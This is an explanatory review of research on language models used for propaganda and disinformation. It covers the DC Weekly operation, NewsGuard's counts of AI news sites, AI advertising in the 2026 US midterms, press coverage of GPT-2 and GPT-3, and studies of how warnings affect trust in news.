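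Until 20 September 2023, the operators copied articles word for word, largely from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, a strongly partisan American site, changing little except the name of the source. For articles published from that day on, searches for exact phrases found no matches. The researchers could still match many of them to an article that another outlet had published the same day, with the same facts, quotations and pictures. One article from 20 September also contained a note that it had been "generated using OpenAI's GPT-3 language model" and did not necessarily reflect the views of Fox News. A model's statement of its own version number is not very reliable, but an operator is unlikely to have added the note on purpose.

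Other leftover notes contained parts of the operators' instructions, such as to favour Donald Trump and the Republicans and to be cynical about NATO. Some included a score for the importance of the source article, such as 75 for a Fox News report on alleged abuses at the American tax authority. The operators were apparently using the model to choose articles as well as rewrite them. None of the six tasks CSET had set GPT-3 in 2021 involved choosing articles.

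Goldstein and colleagues had predicted that operations would become harder to discover once their text no longer repeated. DC Weekly's copied text disappeared, but careless operators left a new kind of clue.

### More articles from more sources

The table compares the site before and after the change. The last four rows show average scores for June and October 2023 from a program that estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely an article is to fit a description.

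| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per day, relative to the busier period before the change | 1 | 2.4 |
| Mixture of topics (average entropy) | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Mentions guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Mentions crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| International news | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The operators cut their output sharply in the two months before they adopted the model. Comparing against that slump would have exaggerated the increase, so Wack and colleagues used the busier months before it as their main baseline. They also found a significant jump in weekly output at the date of adoption, but that test gives more weight to the weeks of the slump.

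To measure the range of topics, the researchers had a program sort the vocabulary into 28 topics and estimate what share p of each article belonged to each topic. They then calculated the article's entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

An article about only one topic has an entropy of zero, and entropy rises as the text is split more evenly among several topics. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.29 if a twelfth of the text is about a second topic and 0.45 if a sixth is.

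The researchers averaged the scores of individual articles, which is an odd way to measure a website's range. A site with one article entirely about football and another entirely about the war in Ukraine would score zero. The higher average shows that single articles mixed more topics, which could be partly due to how the model writes.

The change of sources is better evidence of a wider range. When the operators were copying articles, they needed ones that already had the right slant, and only a few sites supplied them. With a language model, they could take a report from Fox News or translate one from Russian state media, and have the model add the slant.

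The shift towards guns and crime is harder to interpret. Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, less than three weeks after the change, and any news site would have carried more about violence abroad that month. Coverage of both subjects still increased when the researchers allowed for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. The researchers could not tell whether the operators wanted more stories about crime or got them by accident. Taking more articles from Fox News might alone have caused the shift.

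### The survey of 880 Americans

Wack and colleagues then tested whether the new articles were less convincing. They randomly picked ten articles from each period, all about the war in Ukraine so that the change of subjects would not affect the result. After dropping 12 people who had rushed or failed an attention check, they had answers from 880 American adults. Respondents rated how much they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website.

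Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement with their claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ratings of the site's credibility differed by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, also not significant, and respondents were no less willing to share the newer articles.

The operators had therefore more than doubled their output, and the survey found no measurable difference in persuasiveness between the model's articles and the ones they had previously stolen from human writers. In the earlier experiment by Goldstein's team, GPT-3's articles had likewise been about as persuasive as real propaganda.

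Ten articles per period is a small sample, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. Wack and colleagues also did not measure how many people visited DC Weekly, so the site may have published 2.4 times as many articles for the same number of readers.

### Why study a real operation?

In a laboratory test, researchers choose the model, write the prompts and decide how much to edit, and they can only guess whether a propagandist would do the same. At DC Weekly, the operators made these choices for their own purposes. The researchers who studied the site learned about the scoring of source articles only because they were looking at a real operation.

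Comparing one site with its own past also keeps factors such as its design, intended readers and broad political aims constant. If researchers had compared a propaganda site that used a model with one that didn't, they could not have ruled out that the differences arose because the first had more money.

But the operators did not pick 20 September at random. They may have hired people, received a bigger budget or automated other parts of the work at the same time, and the slump beforehand suggests that other changes were under way. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such internal changes. A similar site that kept copying through the autumn would have been a useful control, but DC Weekly was the only outlet in the operation that claimed to be American.

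It is also unclear why a model would have increased output. Copying an article and changing a name takes seconds, so the model can't have saved much writing time. It could plausibly have saved time on choosing articles or given the operators more articles to choose from, but an ordinary program that copied articles automatically could also have raised the number. So the evidence that the model caused the whole increase is only moderately strong, although the evidence that the operators adopted one is very strong.

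DC Weekly is a single case, and its operators made mistakes, but their methods do not seem to have been unusual. After the site was exposed, they quickly set up similar sites that claimed to serve other American cities. NewsGuard's *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda* describes a Russian network of 167 websites that use AI to generate content, with names such as "Boston Times" and "Flagstaff Post".

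### Cases that reached the press

In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) classified 191 cases of misuse that became public between January 2023 and March 2024. The researchers worked at Google but relied on media reports, not the company's own records. They found cases with a tool that monitors social media, blogs and news sites, and added others by searching for terms such as "deepfake", "GPT" and "malicious".

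The catalogue counts the tactics used for each purpose, so a case that involved several tactics counts several times. Attempts to influence public opinion accounted for the largest share (27%), followed by making money from products and services (21%) and scams and fraud (18%). Research demonstrations made up 15%. One of the examples is the trial in which Kreps and Kriner sent letters written by GPT-3 to state legislators, so the figures don't only measure harm by malicious users.

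Fewer than a third of the entries involved text. The most common tactic was impersonating a real person, usually with a cloned voice or a fake video. In one case, automated phone calls imitated President Biden, apparently to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire. Text was more common when someone wanted to produce a lot of content or invent many people. Consultants for a sheriff in Philadelphia, for example, used AI to make up favourable news stories for her campaign website.

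Most cases needed very little technical skill. Marchal and colleagues found only two real attacks on the models themselves outside research, one of them by people trying to stop AI companies from using copyrighted material. This supports Solaiman and colleagues' prediction that easy-to-use tools would bring in unskilled users. However, skilled users are also the most likely to avoid news coverage.

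Only seven of the 258 entries in the researchers' count by medium were cases of tailoring material to particular people. Early forecasters had expected tailoring to be much more common. But a catalogue of press reports is a poor test of that forecast, because a journalist who sees one version of a message usually cannot know that other people received different ones.

Marchal and colleagues warn that the media prefer sensational cases, and that companies may keep attacks on their own systems private. Journalists are more likely to report a fake video of a president than a fluent phishing email or the spam for dubious medical products that OpenAI found among GPT-3's users. Their catalogue is good evidence of the variety of misuse, but its percentages mostly reflect what journalists noticed.

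### Counting machine-written news sites

NewsGuard has kept the longest-running public count of sites that publish largely machine-written news. Its first count, in spring 2023, found 49 sites across seven languages, some producing hundreds of articles a day, according to iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites*. A later count reached 966 sites in 16 languages, according to The Decoder's *NewsGuard identifies nearly 1,000 unreliable AI bot websites in 16 languages*. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, gives a total of 3,006 by March 2026.

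NewsGuard's count of AI-generated news sites has grown sixty-fold in three years, but its method changed in that time. In 2023, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI generated news websites*, its analysts searched for phrases that chatbots typically produce, then used a program to check whether each site was mostly machine-written. This approach would have missed sites whose owners deleted those phrases. By 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information*, NewsGuard was using Pangram Labs' detection software to flag sites with a lot of AI text, and analysts then removed the false alarms.

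The software can find tidier sites, so some of the recent growth may be old sites that the earlier method missed. The Decoder reports that the total doubled within a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Doubling to 3,000 in a year requires an average of only about 125 a month. Either new sites were appearing much faster by March 2026 or the software was finding more existing ones, and the totals alone don't show which.

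Few of these sites resemble DC Weekly. NewsGuard (2026) defines an "AI content farm" as a site that churns out AI-generated and often inaccurate news, either to earn advertising revenue or to spread propaganda. Many exist for the advertising, and their owners may not care whether readers believe the articles. Well-known brands often fund these sites without realising it.

NewsGuard's count of 3,006 sites is strong evidence that many publishers have adopted language models. It is also reasonable evidence that output has increased, since a site with hundreds of articles a day and almost no staff would have been difficult to run before. The count includes no readership figures, so the sites might have a large audience or a tiny one. NewsGuard sells the data to help advertisers and platforms avoid these sites, which gives it a reason to emphasise how fast their number is growing.

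### AI in election campaigns

Campaigns spent little on AI-generated advertisements in the 2024 American election cycle, although many experts had expected that year's presidential election to be the "first AI election" (The Fulcrum, *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats*, 2026). Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that this sum was more than 3,000 times the 2024 total, which must therefore have been about $60,000 at most. Marchal and colleagues' catalogue ends in March 2024, so it covers the early primaries but not the general election.

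The Wesleyan Media Project, a group of academics who track American political advertising, has the most careful count of advertisements made or enhanced with AI for the midterm elections of November 2026. It had found 33 by May. *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) raised the count to 164 in September. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the group had found 220 by mid-October, when spending had reached $137 million. Campaigns spent this money mainly on showing the advertisements, not on AI.

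The Wesleyan list includes advertisements that carried a notice of AI use and ones reported by journalists or the advertising tracker AdImpact. The group's staff also flagged advertisements that looked artificial, which the team then checked. The group calls its total an undercount, because no federal law requires campaigns to disclose AI, and 69% of the advertisements on the September list carried no notice.

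The list can also miss the use of language models, because viewers may notice an artificial face but can't see that a chatbot wrote the script. A campaign could have drafted every speech, email and advertisement with a language model and never appeared on the list. Much of what the list does include isn't misuse in the sense of deliberate deception. For example, a campaign isn't deceiving anyone when it illustrates its argument with an obviously artificial picture under its own name.

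Covert operations are usually discovered differently, by specialists who follow known networks and recognise their habits. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that Russian operatives were spreading false claims about Democratic candidates, AI-manipulated videos of celebrities and posts that imitated real news outlets. The researchers considered these tactics familiar. This method is much better at finding groups that investigators already know than at finding new ones. If new and poorer groups have taken up propaganda, as Goldstein and colleagues predicted, specialists watching the old networks would be slow to notice.

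On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, someone posted a Russian-linked video that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. The video was probably made with AI. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated some of the video's claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The tools thus helped the operators with distribution, which has usually been harder for them than production.

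The number of voters who encountered the claims this way was probably limited. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. However, some search engine users get an AI summary without asking for one, and they may not think of it as a chatbot.

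### Did audiences change their beliefs or votes?

None of these catalogues or counts measures an effect on audiences. The survey on DC Weekly does, but only among people whom the researchers paid to read the articles. The evidence on whether real operations changed beliefs or votes is therefore very thin, and people interpret it in two ways.

Some researchers conclude that the effects are small. By late 2026 many people had used these tools for several years, but researchers had not shown that AI-generated material had decided an election. This is consistent with the argument Simon, Altay and Mercier made in 2023 that a shortage of false content had never been the main obstacle for propagandists. The eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues, in which a chatbot secretly argued with its users, found very little effect even under conditions that few propagandists could match.

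The midterm results also seem to support this reading, but they are almost no evidence of the advertisements' effect, because the Republicans might have lost by more or by less without them. According to Deck, 90% of the AI-generated advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republicans, who then suffered heavy losses. Talarico, one of the candidates most often targeted with deepfakes, won the Texas seat. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI.

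Others argue that effects exist but are hard to measure, and a simple calculation shows the difficulty. If AI propaganda moved the votes of the people who saw it by one percentage point, it could decide a close race. To detect that shift reliably in an evenly divided electorate, researchers would need about 40,000 people who had seen the material and 40,000 who had not, assigned to the two groups at random. In practice people choose what they read, and those who follow a partisan site mostly agreed with it beforehand.

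Some effects might also bypass voters. The story about Zelensky's yachts reached members of Congress while they were debating aid to Ukraine, and a false story that influences a few legislators could matter a good deal without changing any poll. Editors are another small but useful audience. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Darren Linvill of Clemson, one of Wack's co-authors, said the Iranian articles OpenAI exposed in October 2026 read authentically enough for legitimate outlets to publish. We don't know how much difference the model made in either case. Wack and colleagues describe DC Weekly's false stories as carefully crafted, and they could trace mostly the routine news around those stories to the model.

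Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports experts' concern that voters will start to doubt genuine material, another possible harm that would not show up in votes. Marchal and colleagues mention an Indian politician who dismissed embarrassing recordings as deepfakes. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, found that most of the chatbots they tested could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when the chatbots had created the material themselves, so chatbots are little help to a voter who wants to check. But the politician's excuse does not prove that anyone believed it, and a general loss of trust is at least as hard to measure as a change in votes.

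The two readings are partly compatible. The first is probably right about mass persuasion, because a large, general shift in opinion should have left some trace in polls or experiments by now. But misuse could still have shifted a close race by a point or less, or occasionally put a story in front of the right politician, and the methods outside researchers have used so far would detect neither.

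## How the research reached the public

Few people outside the field read the studies of how criminals and propagandists might use language models. Most heard about them through the news, if at all, and the news covered some findings heavily and others hardly at all. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 in February 2019 probably got more attention than any study of misuse before ChatGPT, although OpenAI had done few experiments to support it.

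### "Too dangerous to release"

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The next day the *Independent* published *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019). *Wired* ran a very similar headline, and a *Guardian* writer advised readers to brace for "the robot apocalypse". According to TechTalks' *Why OpenAI's fake news warnings are a bit overblown* (2019), GPT-2 dominated that week's AI news, and the headlines dealt more with OpenAI's refusal to publish the model than with the technical advance.

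In its announcement of GPT-2, OpenAI wrote that it was withholding the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications", but it did not call the model too dangerous to release. It described the decision as an experiment, admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and expected that some other researchers could reproduce the model. It listed four harmful uses it could imagine and four beneficial ones, and it mentioned the model's mistakes, such as writing about fires that burn under water. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's staff later explained that they did not know GPT-2 to be dangerous but could not be sure it was safe. They were more worried about text generators in general than about this one.

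The articles were often better than their headlines. Cockburn quoted OpenAI's statement that a good sample takes a few tries, and noted that OpenAI's example, a story about English-speaking unicorns, had reportedly taken ten. But people who saw only the headline came away believing that OpenAI had judged the model dangerous. The Next Web suggested a duller headline, that OpenAI had improved a text generator. That headline would have left out that OpenAI was withholding its work for fear of misuse, which is news even if the fear turns out to be exaggerated.

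### The charge of publicity-seeking

Many AI researchers blamed OpenAI at least as much as the press. OpenAI had emailed selected journalists beforehand on condition that they publish nothing until an agreed time, so many stories appeared at once. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that journalists had seen the large model but no researchers he knew of had. Another researcher, Anima Anandkumar, accused OpenAI of using the claim of danger as clickbait.

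Zachary Lipton (2019), a machine learning researcher who wrote about the affair on his blog *Approximately Correct*, thought both sides might be partly right. People at OpenAI often talked about AI getting into the wrong hands, so the fake articles may well have alarmed them. But OpenAI also had a history of winning press coverage for immature work by stressing its importance for safety. Lipton agreed that text generators posed some risk, and had thought so since 2015, when he trained a much simpler model to write fake product reviews. His main objection was that GPT-2 was ordinary research. Dozens of labs could have produced something similar within a month or two, so withholding it would achieve nothing.

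Lipton also asked why journalists thought the model was newsworthy. He argued that readers want a constant supply of stories about AI, and that the blogs of famous laboratories give overworked reporters material that is just reliable enough. One of his readers, who ran a research centre at Northwestern University, offered a simpler explanation. Specialists had watched the technology improve step by step, but a program that wrote several coherent paragraphs astonished everyone else. This explanation looks better in hindsight, because OpenAI built GPT-3 and then ChatGPT by extending the same approach.

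Other critics took positions between these two. EFF, an American digital rights group, thought the risks deserved a public debate but warned against hinting at dangers without evidence. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made the case for publishing the model because he felt few people had argued it thoughtfully. He did not say whether OpenAI had been wrong. The AI magazine *The Gradient* published an open letter, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, and a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

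Jack Clark, who helped write the announcement as OpenAI's policy director and later co-founded Anthropic, recalled that some critics had seen the release as "weird marketing for a trinket". In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) conceded that OpenAI had not done enough experiments to justify each of its warnings. For example, it had warned that people might use the model to impersonate others online, but had not tested this. He thought the misuses on OpenAI's list had all happened by 2024, but later than he had expected, with much better models and less serious consequences. The most disruptive use was one OpenAI had not listed, the mass production of poor-quality content to make money.

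Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI by 2025, has conceded less. That year, OpenAI wrote that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it then expected human-level AI to arrive in a sudden leap. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reports that Brundage denied this expectation had played any part in the decision. He said that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, and that many security experts had thanked it for its caution. He feared that the new account would make any concern look alarmist unless someone could prove an imminent danger.

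None of this settles what OpenAI's motives were, but the company could have been sincerely worried and also wanted attention. It openly wanted to start a discussion about when researchers should publish risky work, and it needed publicity to do that. It had also asked several outsiders, including the law professor Ryan Calo, to comment on drafts of the announcement. Its handling of the press is easier to criticise. The Next Web pointed out that half of the email to journalists was about a particular model and half was about the ethics of releasing models in general. Journalists combined the two, as OpenAI might have expected.

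### A trial that few people noticed

Max Weiss had much stronger evidence than OpenAI did in February 2019. He had filled more than half of a federal comment record with text from GPT-2, and people could not tell his comments from real ones. At first, however, the trial was covered mainly by publications for people who work in or with government. Nextgov's *How AI-powered bots could drive the conversation on pending federal regs* (2019) reported it in December 2019, and GCN (2020) followed in January. GCN reported that some of Weiss's comments were neutral or supported Idaho's plan, which made the collection look more natural. The Harvard Gazette, published by his university, interviewed him in February. In January 2021, more than a year after the trial, *Wired* covered it and wrote that it had received little notice.

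It was probably hard to interest a general audience in the trial. Weiss was an undergraduate with no press office, and the smallest version of GPT-2 had been public for months, so the story did not involve a secret model. Reporters also had to explain what a Medicaid waiver is. Nextgov introduced the trial with a more familiar scandal, the fake comments on net neutrality in 2017. It described those comments only as supporting repeal, although millions of them had opposed it.

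### The *Guardian*'s essay

In September 2020 the *Guardian* published an essay by GPT-3 under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" Readers left more than a thousand comments, many about the headline.

According to an editor's note under the essay, the *Guardian* had asked GPT-3 for about 500 words in simple language on why people have nothing to fear from AI, and had supplied an opening in which the writer introduces itself as an artificial intelligence. GPT-3 produced eight essays, and the editors combined what they considered the best parts. They said they could have run any of the eight whole, and that the editing took less time than for many human opinion pieces.

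The Next Web's *The Guardian's GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) objected that the newspaper had not published the eight original GPT-3 outputs or shown its edits. Daniel Leufer, a fellow at Mozilla, wrote that the originals would have been interesting, whereas the edited version would do nothing but mislead people who skip the small print. A propagandist might also edit a model's output, so the essay could have been useful evidence of how much work this method saves. But nobody can judge that without seeing the originals and knowing how long the editing took.

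When CSET published its tests of GPT-3 in May 2021, it nevertheless introduced the model with a list of achievements that included the essay, which it described as an opinion piece GPT-3 had drafted for the *Guardian*. Route Fifty's *Report Highlights How AI Could Amplify Future Disinformation Campaigns* (2021) also used the essay to introduce CSET's work to its readers, who are mostly state and local officials. CSET's word "drafted" is fair, but the essay had become famous partly because of a misleading headline, and it was now being used as evidence of what GPT-3 could do.

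### "Dupe human readers"

CSET's report received wide coverage. Axios described what GPT-3 could do with an experienced human operator as "nothing less than frightening". *Wired* said in its headline that the technology could write disinformation and "dupe human readers". The specialist press was still covering the report months later, and in September 2021 Breaking Defense repeated the researchers' description of GPT-3 as "autocomplete on steroids".

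"Dupe" was a poor description of the main result, which was that some respondents changed their answers after reading GPT-3's arguments. An honest leaflet can have the same effect. *Wired* did report what the survey measured, including the doubling of opposition to sanctions on China. The survey's limitations take longer to explain than that figure, which is easy to remember.

The Next Web's *GPT-3's ability to 'write disinformation' is being wildly overstated by the media* (2021) praised the research and criticized the coverage, but it exaggerated GPT-3's weaknesses. It claimed that GPT-3 was at least as likely to answer a simple question with gibberish as with a sensible sentence. It also claimed that CSET's researchers had found GPT-3's articles practically useless for deceiving people, but CSET had rated GPT-3 as good at developing a story from a headline.

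Some practical information did reach the public. Ben Buchanan of CSET told Axios that generated text is hard to identify, so platforms would do better to remove the fake accounts that spread it. Axios also reported that researchers at the Chinese company Huawei had built a Chinese-language model as large as GPT-3 and planned to give it away. The planned release mattered more for future misuse than whether GPT-3 could dupe anyone, because it meant that OpenAI's control over its own customers would not be enough to prevent misuse.

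### A score without a comparison

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, it also published early results from Sarah Kreps's team at Cornell. The security company Sophos (2019) reported that GPT-2's text had scored up to 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, but the experiment had included no genuine article for comparison. Sophos also reported that extremists could train the model to write propaganda, but that OpenAI had seen no sign of them doing so.

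Kreps and colleagues' other main finding, that GPT-2's stories did not change anyone's views on immigration, seems to have attracted much less attention. It is hard to write a headline about opinions that stayed the same. Timing may also be part of the reason, since reporters were already writing about GPT-2 when the credibility scores came out, whereas the full paper followed in 2020.

The reports that reached the most people had either a famous name attached or a frightening claim that fitted into one line. The quality of the evidence made little difference. OpenAI's announcement and the *Guardian*'s essay had the weakest evidence and the largest audiences, while Weiss's trial on a real institution initially reached a specialist audience.

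### Old warnings about a new product

After the release of ChatGPT, editors suddenly wanted stories about what such systems might do. The Columbia Journalism Review cited data suggesting that, within six months of its launch, ChatGPT received about as much coverage as cryptocurrencies had in 2021, when the price of Bitcoin peaked. It attributed the breathless tone of some of this coverage to falling advertising revenue, smaller newsrooms and the need to attract readers from search engines. Lipton had made a similar complaint about the coverage of GPT-2 four years earlier. *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis's later study of company websites, statements by prominent technologists and articles in the *New York Times*, also concluded that the press and influential promoters had built up the excitement together.

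In January 2023, the Associated Press reported that researchers had asked ChatGPT to write articles making debunked claims, such as that COVID-19 vaccines are unsafe (Klepper, 2023). Klepper presented propaganda as another activity in which AI was beginning to compete with people.

In February 2023, ChatGPT was only about two months old and there was little evidence of how propagandists were using it, so journalists turned to older studies. A *New York Times* article that month about disinformation researchers' fears of chatbots cited OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2 and the Middlebury Institute's 2020 study of GPT-3. According to CSET, the newspaper also cited CSET's new study with OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory in an article on the dangers of chatbots. That study had come out in January, when interest was very high.

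It was reasonable to revive this work, since the researchers had thought about the problem for years and had used models that few others could use. But a finding about GPT-3 in 2020 does not show what ChatGPT would write in 2023. ChatGPT refused some requests but was easier to use, so the old results might have overstated or understated the new risk.

Some of the original caution also disappeared. NewsGuard's *Misinformation Monitor* (2023) reported that OpenAI researchers had warned in 2019 that the company's "chat service" would make disinformation campaigns cheaper. The warning was about GPT-2, and OpenAI had no chat service in 2019. Solaiman and colleagues had written only that the model could lower costs, and said in the same sentence that they were unsure how best to describe the risk. They had also found minimal evidence of misuse.

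### What officials heard

At least some American officials heard about the risk directly from OpenAI, not only through newspapers. In mid-2019 the company testified in Congress about synthetic media, including text. Clark spoke at the Global Engagement Center, a US government body that countered foreign propaganda, and OpenAI consulted policymakers in defence and intelligence before deciding whether to release the larger versions of GPT-2. These officials learned about the risk more than three years before most of the public could try anything like GPT-2, but mainly from the company that had built it and had an interest in how they responded.

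In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that one of his greatest concerns was the models' ability to persuade people and to spread disinformation in one-to-one conversations. Goldstein and colleagues had described this tactic four months earlier in the study they wrote with OpenAI staff. The tactic was still a forecast when Altman testified, and the largest experiment on persuasion in conversation came two years later.

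Clark has since become wary of using such forecasts to justify policy. In his experience, people who understand a technology can often predict what others will do with it, but are bad at predicting when, on what scale and with what consequences. He still supports one recommendation from the GPT-2 announcement, that governments should systematically monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society. Cockburn quoted it at the end of his article, but it attracted so little discussion afterwards that Clark, who had helped write it, had forgotten it by the time he reread the announcement in 2024.

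### Did publicity encourage misuse?

OpenAI attributed forum discussions about misusing GPT-2 to media attention, but found no sign that anyone had acted on them. This is only weak evidence that later coverage was harmless, because a forum user who read about machine-written propaganda in 2019 would have had to learn to run GPT-2, while anyone who read about ChatGPT in 2023 could try it within minutes.

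Clark suspects that the publicity had another unwanted effect, because OpenAI's refusal to publish GPT-2 made other researchers keener to build and release similar models. The group at Brown University fits this explanation, since it released its copy partly to prove that it could be done. But Clark also names Grover, whose makers at first withheld their largest versions, as OpenAI had done. The Munich student who reproduced GPT-2 also decided against publishing it. The attention seems to have encouraged some researchers to release their models and made others more careful, and nobody knows which group was larger.

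### What warnings do to readers

In 2019 OpenAI wrote that people would have to be more sceptical of text they found online, and Solaiman and colleagues hoped that the staged release would give everyone time to get used to mistrusting "everything they read a little more". Two later studies tested how such warnings affect people.

The larger practical test took place at the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a major German newspaper. For *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2025), Campante, Durante and colleagues made randomly chosen readers aware of how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI-generated images. The team then tracked what these readers did on the newspaper's website and whether they kept their subscriptions.

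| Outcome | Effect of the warning |
|---|---|
| Concern about misinformation | Up by 0.3 standard deviations |
| Trust in news, including the newspaper itself | Down by 0.1 standard deviations |
| Daily visits to the newspaper's digital content soon afterwards | Up by 2.5% |
| Subscribers still paying after five months | Up by 1.1% |

The last figure meant that about a third fewer subscribers left. It was small because only around 3% would have cancelled in those five months without the warning.

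Readers trusted the newspaper less but used it more. Campante and colleagues explain that a reliable source becomes more valuable as fakes become more common, even if people trust it a little less than before.

The result suits newspapers, and one member of Campante and colleagues' team works for the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, but the random assignment and the records of actual visits make the result hard to dismiss. It is less clear how far it applies elsewhere, because the participants already read a respected newspaper and could turn to it when they became worried. People without a news source they trust might respond to the same warning by reading less news. The warning also concerned images, which readers may find more disturbing than machine-written text.

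*Echoes of Doubt* (2025) describes an online experiment that tested how information about generative AI affects people's judgment of the news. The researchers distinguished between a warning that helps people tell true stories from false ones and one that only makes them more inclined to think any story is false. They found that learning about generative AI made news less believable.

General doubt can do more harm than good when most of what people read is true. Suppose someone reads 95 accurate stories and 5 false ones and believes them all. If a warning makes them reject a tenth of each kind, they will reject 19 accurate stories for every false one. Simon, Altay and Mercier had argued in 2023 that the average internet user sees very little misinformation. If they are right, a warning that makes people doubt everything equally would mostly lead them to reject accurate news.

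## How the early work shaped later research and safeguards

Many later safeguards resemble what the early researchers recommended, but that alone does not show the research caused them. A company may ban spam because its staff read a study, or because customers complained. The evidence of influence is stronger when later researchers cite an earlier study or reuse its tools, or when a company says that a finding changed its plans. People also carried ideas from the early work into later work, because very few had worked on the subject before ChatGPT.

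### Research on a company's terms

Five of the 15 people who signed OpenAI's final report on GPT-2 were from the Cornell and Middlebury teams studying the model. Miles Brundage of OpenAI co-wrote Cornell's main paper. Two of the CSET researchers who tested GPT-3, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova, later wrote the January 2023 forecast with OpenAI staff. Participants in the workshop behind that forecast included Brundage, Alex Newhouse of the Middlebury team and Shahar Avin, who had co-written *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* in 2018.

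Outsiders needed OpenAI's help to study the larger versions of GPT-2 before the company published them, and to study GPT-3 while it was in private beta. Solaiman and colleagues list what OpenAI learned from its outside partners among the reasons it felt confident enough to publish the two largest versions of GPT-2. This is one of the few cases in which a company has said that outside research on misuse influenced a release.

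OpenAI published a summary of the agreement it offered its partners in 2019. Partners could use the model only for purposes listed in their own agreement and had to report their progress every four weeks. They had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher and needed its written approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The agreement strictly limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's.

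The limit on refusals gave the researchers some protection, although OpenAI decided what counted as a safety ground. There is no sign that OpenAI blocked a paper. Middlebury published samples of extremist text by GPT-2, which were unflattering to the company, and Cornell published its finding that the model's stories did not change readers' views on immigration.

The arrangement may have had more effect on which questions researchers asked. A team that has negotiated access to a model will naturally study what the model can do. Access does not help the team find out whether propagandists are short of writers or whether readers see what they publish, and these questions received less attention before ChatGPT. Max Weiss used the version of GPT-2 that anyone could download, so he did not need a company's approval to test a government website. The partners' expertise also explains much of the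 pattern, since a centre on terrorism would probably have studied extremist text anyway. OpenAI's other two partners studied bias and the detection of generated text, so it had not chosen only propaganda researchers.

### The rival agenda of 2021

Other researchers thought the main problem was unintended harm from language models. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether the models had become too big. They began with the environment, citing an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for the best design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. They argued that the people most exposed to climate change, such as those in the Maldives, are among the least likely to benefit from models that work best in English.

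Bender and colleagues also objected to the training data. Text from the internet over-represents young people and rich countries and contains a good deal of racism and misogyny, which a model can absorb and repeat. They recommended that developers collect only as much text as they can properly document. Banning dishonest users does not address these harms, because honest users encounter them too, so developers have to address them earlier, when they decide what to build and what to train it on.

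The paper became famous partly because of a dispute at Google, where Timnit Gebru co-led the AI ethics team. In December 2020 she tweeted that the company had fired her after a disagreement over the paper; Google said she had resigned. Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021) reports that search traffic for "large language models" went from zero to 100 the following week, presumably on a relative scale. Outside researchers had to negotiate with OpenAI for access, but Gebru's case suggests that employees may be less free than outsiders to criticise a company's models.

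Google's sister company DeepMind produced a broader survey. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, described 21 risks in six areas:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxic language
- leaks of private or sensitive information
- false or misleading answers
- malicious use
- harm from treating a chatbot as if it were human
- damage to jobs, creative work and the environment, and unequal access

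"Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models" (2021) classified each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". The risk that models would misinform honest users was observed. Disinformation, fraud and help with writing malicious code were anticipated, and more research was needed to establish how likely they were. This was a fair summary at the time, when there was plenty of evidence that models made mistakes but little that criminals or propagandists were using them.

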